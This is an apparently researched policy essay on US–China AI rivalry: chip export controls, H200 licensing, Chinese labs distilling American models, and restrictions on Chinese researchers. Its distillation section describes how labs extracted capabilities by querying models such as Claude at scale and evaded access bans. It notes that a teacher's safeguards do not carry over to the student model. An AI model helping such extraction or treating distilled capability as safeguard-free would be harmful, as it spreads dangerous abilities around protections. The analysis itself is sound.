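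DeepSeek's decision to release its models openly may have explanations other than the chip controls. The Chinese government was encouraging open and collaborative innovation by 2015, and its five-year plan for 2021–2025 promoted open-source software before the controls began. Meta released its Llama models openly without facing any export controls. Companies that are behind also commonly give a product away to attract users from the leader.

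Jin and colleagues looked for a change in behaviour around four American policy dates:

- 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories, became law
- 7 October 2022, when the first controls on AI chips came out
- 17 October 2023, when Washington tightened them
- 2 December 2024, when it revised the export rules again

They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a programmer's own copy of a project, usually made to use or change it. The researchers compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity they linked to China with activity they linked to the United States, for five weeks before and after each date. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about one fork a week for every eight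 projects. The difference was largest around the export controls.

The comparison with other projects controls for anything that changed all Chinese activity on GitHub equally. But the researchers couldn't see where most programmers were, so they assigned every fork before 6 p.m. to China and every later one to the United States. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the American morning.

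The dates cause problems too. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, so some of the activity after the rule may have been a reaction to V3. For the October 2022 controls, the baseline was the week before, which largely coincided with China's National Day holiday, so activity would probably have risen anyway when people returned to work. Comparing language-model projects with others should correct for some of that, but the 0.143 figure doesn't include that correction.

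Jin and colleagues report associations and don't claim that the controls caused the rise. Making a copy also takes only a few seconds and doesn't show that anyone built a better model. The study is modest evidence that Chinese programmers turned to open models when American policy became more restrictive.

The same researchers found that after 2022 China published more papers on saving compute and memory, relative to the United States. But they measured the gap in the number of papers, which would also have grown if Chinese scientists had published more about AI in general. A change in the share of papers about efficiency would be more informative.

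Openness also limits what China can gain from its efficiency. American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers about as often as Chinese researchers do, and researchers at US companies use them too. An American lab can study DeepSeek's published methods and use them with a much larger supply of chips.

### Separating induced innovation from ordinary progress

The most useful evidence would be a year-by-year record of how much compute labs in each country needed to reach the same level of ability. If Chinese labs suddenly became more efficient after a new export control and labs elsewhere didn't, the control would be a plausible cause. American labs rarely publish their training costs, so a reliable comparison isn't possible for now. This secrecy may also make Chinese labs look more inventive than they are, since outsiders can read DeepSeek's methods but not OpenAI's.

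Another test is whether engineers economised most on what the US had restricted. V4, which came out after the US restricted high-bandwidth memory, cut memory use more than computation. That fits the induced-innovation theory, but DeepSeek also designed V4 for very long texts, which take a lot of memory on any company's chips.

Comparing Chinese companies with small labs elsewhere would also help. Mistral in France, for example, can legally buy any Nvidia chip but has much less money than the big American AI companies. If such labs made the same advances at about the same time, tight budgets or the field's general progress would explain those advances better than export controls would.

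DeepSeek's internal records could settle more than any of these comparisons, because they would show when each project began, which alternatives the engineers rejected and whether they would have chosen differently with more chips. The clearest public example of a choice the controls forced is DeepSeek's decision not to split calculations across H800s during training. Most of V3's low cost came from techniques that DeepSeek would have wanted anyway, though a shortage of chips may have made it pursue them harder.

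## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China again

If US export controls push China towards self-reliance, relaxing them should reduce that pressure. Washington has relaxed them twice, first for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and then for the much stronger H200. Both times, Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government held the companies back from buying them.

### From the H20 to the H200

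The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China.

The Commerce Department published the terms on 13 January 2026. According to McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, the terms allowed chips up to 13 times as powerful as before, but capped sales of each model at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters also had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay any American order and that the chips wouldn't serve China's military. Nvidia had to ship the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, before sending them to China.

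McGuire thought strict enforcement of these conditions would block most sales, while loose enforcement wouldn't prevent misuse, because officials have few ways to prove a certificate false. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and Commerce licensed 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, although the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. The approvals ran from December to May, and the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

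By then the main obstacle was in Beijing. Chinese authorities were blocking or rationing H200 imports in January, and in April the US commerce secretary said Nvidia hadn't sold any. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case.

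Even then, each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The American rule presumed against sales to Chinese-owned data centres outside China, but US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Hong Kong was about the only place where both governments would accept the chips in large numbers.

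By early November, about 600,000 H200s had accumulated in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen but did not settle their disputes over AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

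The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile. If an H200 sells for $30,000 (an assumption, since Nvidia doesn't publish the price), $2.4 billion pays for 80,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would have cost about $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, the number of H200s that reached the mainland legally is probably in the tens of thousands.

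### How much compute was at stake

The common estimate that the rule would let China buy about a million H200s comes from McGuire's analysis. Nvidia had sold around 2 million in the United States, and the rule capped sales to China at half of that. CNAS (2026) assumed 2 million was the worldwide total and that 85% had gone to American buyers, which lowers the cap to 850,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the limit at about 890,000, including a comparable chip from AMD. Commerce's 879,868 approvals come close to these figures, so it seems to have licensed nearly everything its rule allowed.

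McGuire calculated that a million H200s would add 250% to the compute China would install in 2026 using only Chinese chips. That implies Chinese production equivalent to 400,000 H200s. Epoch AI's newer estimate for Huawei alone is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so by this estimate a million H200s would add about 114%. The table applies both estimates to other quantities, treating every chip as an H200.

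| H200s reaching China | Added compute, using McGuire's estimate of Chinese output | Added compute, using Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80,000 (rough estimate of actual sales) | 20% | 9% |
| 880,000 (American licences) | 220% | 100% |
| 3.4 million (applications) | 850% | 386% |

The outcome depended much more on how many chips the US and Chinese governments let through than on which estimate of Chinese output is right. In late 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, and companies later applied for more than three million.

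McGuire also worried about the precedent. If Washington applied the same formula to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s, which he thought would increase the compute it installed in 2027 by more than 1,000%.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

The controls may have created a drive for self-reliance in China that Washington can no longer reverse. If so, Beijing would probably have been fairly relaxed about American chips before the controls and stayed wary after Washington eased them. Or the drive may never have depended on the controls, in which case Beijing would start shutting out foreign chips once Chinese ones could replace them, whatever Washington did. Beijing may also have been bargaining while it protected its chipmakers. It would then probably refuse chips that Chinese companies could supply, make exceptions where they couldn't, and relent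 if Washington offered something better.

In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had made exceptions, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly under 200,000 in total. For inference, or running finished models, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Beijing was admitting American chips where it had no good substitute and saving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

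Beijing limited purchases of the H200 and accepted a shortage of compute to keep customers for its own chipmakers. Fear of another American ban does not easily explain this on its own. A government worried only about losing supply would let its companies buy as many H200s as they could while sales were legal, much as Huawei stockpiled foreign memory. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, interprets Beijing's behaviour the same way in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

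Chinese companies evidently wanted Nvidia's chips despite their government's reluctance. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allowed, worth over $35 billion at list price.

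Beijing's behaviour before 2022 seems to support the idea that the controls changed its mind. Officials urged companies to buy Chinese chips but didn't ration Nvidia's. However, they also had much less of a domestic chip industry to protect. By June 2026, analysts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026) considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series comparable to the H200 by some measures, though it is well behind on others. Beijing may simply have waited until it could do without Nvidia.

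The evidence for bargaining is mixed. When Trump approved the H200, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations warned that China might refuse it, as it had refused the H20, and come back asking for Blackwell. The H20 episode looks like a successful negotiation, because Beijing turned down one chip and Washington offered a much better one within months, though Beijing may not have planned it that way. Refusing the H200 did not get Beijing Blackwell chips, which were still under American controls in November 2026, three months after Beijing had started letting some H200s in. A shortage of compute at Chinese labs explains the decision to let them in at least as well as a negotiating strategy does.

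Protecting local chipmakers is therefore the best-supported motive, but it fits all three explanations. Beijing may have wanted to protect them all along, or the controls may have strengthened that motive by giving Huawei a market that Beijing now wants to keep.

A better test would require an offer that China could trust. In 19 months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 with a cap and a tariff, and then stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Chinese officials watching this would plan for the next ban even while accepting chips. A stable promise of supply might have produced a different response, though it's hard to see how an American president could make one that Congress or a successor couldn't withdraw.

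If the controls created China's drive for self-reliance but lifting them doesn't weaken it, critics of the controls have a good argument against the 2022 decisions but a much weaker one for reversing them now.

### The argument over dependence

The main argument for selling to China is that developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software will stay dependent on an American supplier. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made this argument for years. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reported. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake, since even its limited sales to China in 2026 brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter.

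Dependence also gives Washington some leverage, but using that leverage shows Chinese buyers why they need another supplier, as stopping the H20 did in April 2025. Beijing can also limit its companies' dependence even when they would gladly accept it, as it did with the H200.

IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that sales would do little to slow China's move to domestic chips. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's total compute without replacing Huawei's. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Chinese chips by requiring state bodies to buy them and restricting foreign ones in critical infrastructure. This argument seems right while the shortage lasts. If Huawei could supply the whole market, every Nvidia sale would take one from a Chinese competitor, and the argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips would be stronger.

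Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the 2022 controls came in, called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes him and summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article in which he and Tal Feldman argued that the right policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or levelling off. If superintelligence is achievable, they argued, rivals would struggle to copy it quickly, and Washington should tighten controls across the whole chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

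Brookings accepted that reasoning but argued in February 2026 that building ever larger models had "hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming interchangeable products. Delaying China by a few years would then be worth little, while the controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

AI has advanced rapidly since February, so Brookings' own reasoning now supports strict controls. The benefits of Chinese dependence on Nvidia would also build slowly, as developers kept using its software, whereas a Chinese lab can use an H200 as soon as it has the power to run it. If the critical period for AI safety comes within a few years, the extra compute would shrink the American lead before dependence had much chance to protect it.

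In the other half of its argument, about the lost market, Brookings assumed that Washington decided how much of the Chinese market American companies could keep. The US Commerce Department licensed nearly 880,000 chips for sale to China, but Beijing kept most of them out.

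## Distillation and limits on Chinese access to American models

Chinese labs can benefit from American AI without importing American chips, by training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, could keep China near the frontier even if no US policy had ever angered Beijing, because each better model an American company sells gives Chinese labs something better to copy. American companies and the US government have tried to stop it, with little success so far.

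### How one model learns from another

A lab first records the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, to a large set of questions. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. For each token in the teacher's answer, the student estimates the probability p that this token would come next. Training reduces a penalty of −ln p, which is 2.3 for a token given a probability of 10% and 0.1 for one given 90%. After enough examples, the student writes answers much like the teacher's.

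Distillation does not always require many examples. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query.

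Style, reasoning patterns and skill at tasks such as coding transfer well. Worked reasoning is especially valuable because the student trains on the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards didn't transfer.

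A developer that distills another company's model still needs chips. The student is usually a large model already trained on a huge body of text, and the developer needs computing power for that training and for serving customers later. Anthropic says Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude models between May and July 2026, each consisting of a request and a response. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens each, these would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to train V4. A small amount of good material can matter a lot late in training, but the student has to learn most of what it knows from other sources.

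The teacher's answers also don't reveal how its developers built it or which experiments failed. However, a lab with access to a strong model can use it to do research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs. Selling access can therefore help a rival even without distillation, and this will matter more as AI does more of the research.

A model distilled from another normally stays behind it because nobody can copy a model's answers before the model exists. Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Shanghai company MiniMax, which moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax still had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result, while Anthropic could already be working on the next model.

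A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher, especially at tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. The student tries many solutions, the teacher only grades them, and the student learns from the ones that work. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude this way.

### How much of China's progress it explains

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying from American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes developing a frontier model much quicker and cheaper.

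The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after both came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the versions that alarmed investors in January 2025.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it described campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February, including 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot. It counted 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the number it had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic may have become better at detecting such exchanges, so the true growth could be smaller. Some of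 the exchanges were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the companies passed to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training, but the totals don't show how many exchanges were used to train any model.

Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the American agencies had provided no evidence. Anthropic explains some of its reasoning. For example, it linked one campaign to Moonshot because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. That supports the claim that copying took place, but a count of exchanges can't show how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms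 of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees came closer to the official's view, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

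In testimony to Congress in April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called the distillation campaigns serious but said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to research that American scientists recognise as original, such as DeepSeek's method of handling long texts with less computation, which other Chinese labs have adopted. Chan doesn't work for either government or any of the labs, but he testified before Anthropic published its much larger counts, and he didn't estimate how many months of progress came from distillation.

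The US official and the people close to Chinese developers could both be right, because distillation works best on a model that is already good. A hypothetical Chinese lab might be 18 months behind with neither strong engineering nor distilled data, 14 months behind with either one alone, and 6 months behind with both. Losing either one would undo 8 of the 12 months it had gained, so either could reasonably be called the main reason for its progress. A Chinese lab could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model with and without answers from American models, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

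Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a rough test of what distillation leaves out. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. K3 came close to the best American models overall but did much worse on difficult cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test by British and American government institutes that used 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases on average, while K3 didn't do so in any.

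Distillation may transfer the hardest skills poorly, but Moonshot also had less computing power. The American models had another advantage in the test, because the institutes had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. If Claude had refused such requests from Moonshot, Moonshot would have had few good answers to copy. In that case, safeguards meant to prevent misuse may also have slowed the spread of a dangerous ability to China.

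These findings bear on the earlier argument that a shortage of chips made Chinese engineers more inventive. Anthropic says their progress depended partly on American models, and that people who didn't know about the distillation wrongly took it as proof that chip controls don't work. It adds that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. Both points support the case for chip controls, but they also mean a lead in models is easier to copy than it looked.

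The chip controls may have made distillation more attractive. Chan describes it as one way Chinese labs cope with a shortage of computing power. But distillation is so cheap that they would probably have used it anyway. Even American companies with plenty of chips routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions.

### Attempts to close the channel

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its terms also forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's output without permission, and OpenAI has a similar restriction with some exceptions.

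Chinese labs have got around these bans. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports on a letter to senators dated 10 June 2026, in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's later total for May to July was 151 million, so at least 122 million of those exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missed in the first count.

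Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, explains that students, professors and programmers in China, as well as AI labs, pay for unauthorised access to American models, which supports a profitable grey market. Uren expects this market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because so many people want access for ordinary purposes.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department, apparently worried about cyberattacks, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the order, which was soon lifted, covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched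 both models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Uren thinks the order probably prevented Chinese labs from distilling the two models, but only by preventing almost everyone from using them. The order didn't cover Anthropic's slightly older Opus models, which were the main targets of the campaigns the company described. It also lasted less than three weeks, too short to show what a lasting ban would do to Chinese progress. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July.

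Washington could punish the companies instead. Uren notes that in June it was reportedly preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Fear of retaliation can therefore keep Washington from acting against distillation even when it knows which companies are responsible.

The September advisory mainly recommended that American companies improve their defences by looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing what they find and subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make copied data less useful, but honest users who are wrongly suspected will get worse answers too.

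### How China has responded

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the day after the advisory came out. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who called distillation a normal practice and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The ministry had claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That month, Chinese officials told American counterparts in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

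Beijing also encourages Chinese companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, according to government documents that Reuters reviewed. The documents do not tell companies to copy American models. Chinese companies have written software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the training material. Some of these projects date from 2024 and 2025, so not all of this work is a response to the American restrictions of 2026.

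If American companies blocked distillation, Chinese labs might put more effort into producing their own data and methods, and eventually become stronger competitors. The Shanghai researchers who trained Alibaba's model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. This argument against restrictions resembles the one for keeping China dependent on Nvidia, and it has the same weakness. Chinese labs gain useful abilities immediately, while any damage to their originality would take years to show. They can also copy American models and do original research at the same time, as DeepSeek appears to have done.

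### Running faster or leaking less

An internal Google memo, leaked in 2023 and cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, argued that leading AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop others from catching up. If that's true, a country that speeds up its own research also speeds up its rival's.

In a simple model, the rival advances only by copying the leader and always reaches the leader's level five months later. The lead is then five months whether the leader advances slowly or quickly. If the leader doubles its pace, the difference in ability between the two also doubles, but the leader gains no extra time and both countries reach dangerous abilities sooner.

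The model is an exaggeration, because Chinese labs also do a lot of their own research. A leader that speeds up could pull away in areas where Chinese labs rely on that research. But if they would otherwise fall behind, copying limits how far, and the limit depends on how quickly they can access American models and learn from them.

Defenders of lead-seeking can reply that better security would make d longer, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or an earlier preview version, neither of which was open to the general public. Anthropic might have missed some attempts, but a model that few people can use is harder to copy through its answers. If American companies waited an extra six months before selling each new model, Chinese labs could be delayed by up to six months in distilling it.

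That delay would cost the companies sales, and each would worry that an American competitor would release first. They would probably need an agreement or a government rule to hold back together. Even then, strict limits on access wouldn't protect the model from theft, or hide the fact that an approach works once a company announces what its model can do, as OpenAI did with o1.

Leakage is therefore a better argument against relying on speed alone than against seeking a lead. A lab can continue its research at full pace and delay public release, although it would have to protect a powerful model that few outsiders had tested. Slowing the research would also slow a rival that relied on copying, but it isn't the only way to keep that rival from catching up.

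## US restrictions on Chinese researchers and the talent gap

Researchers know things that a model's answers don't reveal, such as which experiments failed, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Since 2018 the US government has tried to limit what Chinese students and scientists can learn in American laboratories and pass on to China. If it stops Nvidia from selling a chip to China, Chinese labs have one chip fewer, but restricting researchers could add to those labs' staff, because someone who can't work in California may take a job in Beijing.

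### How the restrictions work

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit, including from universities. But many of the cases against academics concerned whether they had disclosed jobs or grants in China to American funders. Officials investigated at least 150 scientists and charged about two dozen, according to the South China Morning Post. Many of the prosecutions collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

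Funding agencies ran their own investigations. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, began asking universities about scientists who might have failed to disclose foreign support. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, about 90% of them over links to China, and some lost their grants or their jobs. The Daily Northwestern (2025) reported that the National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and ended 16 others between 2019 and October 2023, most of them over links to China.

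In May 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The government hasn't published a list of the institutions, so applicants often can't tell whether the rule covers them.

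In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later, as part of a trade truce, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he talked of admitting 600,000. The threat may still have deterred applicants, since a doctorate takes five years or more and a policy that had reversed within weeks could change again.

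The $100,000 fee that Trump introduced in September 2025 applies to every nationality. Employers pay it when they request an H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, for someone outside the United States. Its stated purpose was to protect American workers rather than to guard secrets. A big AI company can afford it for a researcher it badly wants, but many universities can't. Foreign students who go straight from an American degree to an American job are generally exempt. In February 2026 the government began to favour better-paid applicants in the H-1B lottery, which probably helps AI researchers.

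### The case for keeping people out

The clearest case of espionage in AI involves Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. Students have spied too. Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago on a student visa in 2013, collected information on American engineers and scientists for Chinese intelligence and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

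These cases prove that the danger is real but not that it is common. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote that four years of investigations had produced very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China. That is a serious criticism of the programme, but investigators who spent much of their time on undeclared grants weren't well placed to measure how much theft there was.

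Defenders of the restrictions can also point out that a Chinese student can learn to build AI models at an American university and legally take the skill home. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives the example of Yang Zhilin. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he led widely cited research, and in 2023 he founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

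There is some evidence that cutting research ties with the United States slows China down, since the Chinese firms that patented less after being added to the Entity List were the ones that had worked with American inventors. CSIS accepts that limiting China's access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever its wider effects, but thinks policymakers should know how it harms the United States.

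### What the pressure did to science

The most detailed study of this harm covers medicine and biology, not AI. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 senior American scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group published about 2% fewer papers than expected from the second group's record, and citations of their work fell by about 10%.

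The decline started in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on Chinese partners. Both facts suggest that the investigations caused it, though the China Initiative began in the same year and its effect is hard to separate. Scientists with Chinese partners had also been publishing nearly twice as many papers a year as those without, so the pressure fell on some of America's most productive researchers.

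Fewer citations could mean that the research got worse or that other scientists became reluctant to cite it. Jia and colleagues couldn't tell which from the data, so they interviewed 12 scientists. Several had lost access to students, laboratories and machines in China. Two said they had done their best work with Chinese colleagues and expected to have less impact without them.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to study the effect of US–China tensions more broadly. It found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to leave. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate, and those who finished one became 4% less likely to stay.

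The effect on the American lead depends equally on what happened in China, and the two studies differ on that. Flynn and colleagues found no similar loss of productivity among researchers in China. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most damaged by the investigations grew more slowly in both countries. Where the estimated damage was 10 percentage points greater, American output was about 3.4% lower and Chinese output about 5.3% lower, relative to other countries. By those figures, the pressure may have hurt China more. But this is only a correlation across fields, and the pandemic could have affected China's laboratories differently from other countries' laboratories.

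Much of the effect seems to have come from fear. Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy changes alone can't explain their results. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, about 61% had thought about leaving the country, and about 45% of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying again. These findings fit with the NIH research, but many scientists who think about leaving may stay, and those with grievances may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

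Suspicion of Chinese partners extends beyond officials to scientists. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, gave American policymakers and scientists research proposals that differed only in the location of a key partner. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal if the partner was in China rather than Germany, and this was also true of Asian scientists. Ending a programme such as the China Initiative may therefore leave much of its effect in place.

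Patent data suggest a milder effect. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the patents that Chinese applicants filed abroad and that foreign applicants filed in China from 2015 to 2020, across about 39,000 narrow fields of technology. It found no significant overall effect from the tensions. The losses were in a limited number of fields, typically ones that draw heavily on basic science and in which China was close behind the United States. AI fits that description fairly well. However, companies file foreign patents mainly to protect their products in a market, so patent counts miss most of what a student learns in a laboratory.

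### Fewer arrivals or more departures

China's share of the world's AI talent can grow because fewer Chinese researchers move to the United States, because more of those already there leave, or because China trains and keeps more people who would never have moved. Public arguments about a "brain drain" often fail to distinguish these causes, although US policy affects them to very different degrees.

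The figures most people quote come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo built from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MIT Technology Review (2024) explains that the tracker recorded where the papers' authors came from, studied and worked. It treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. Sheehan, who worked on the first edition, and Zhuang give results for both years the tracker covers.

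| Share of sampled researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |

China's gain seems to have come from researchers who were new to the top of the field and already working in China, not from a large movement of people from the United States. If nearly everyone at the Chinese institutions had also studied in China, then Chinese-educated researchers working abroad made up about 18% of the sample in 2019 and about 20% in 2022.

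Some of those newcomers might have gone abroad in earlier years. In 2019, 63% of Chinese-educated researchers worked outside China. If that share had held in 2022, those abroad would have made up about 30% of the sample instead of 20%. The difference of about 10 percentage points is an upper estimate of what foreign countries lost, because it assumes that American universities and companies would have increased their hiring of Chinese researchers as fast as China produced them. The pandemic also accounts for some of the difference, because it closed borders for part of the period.

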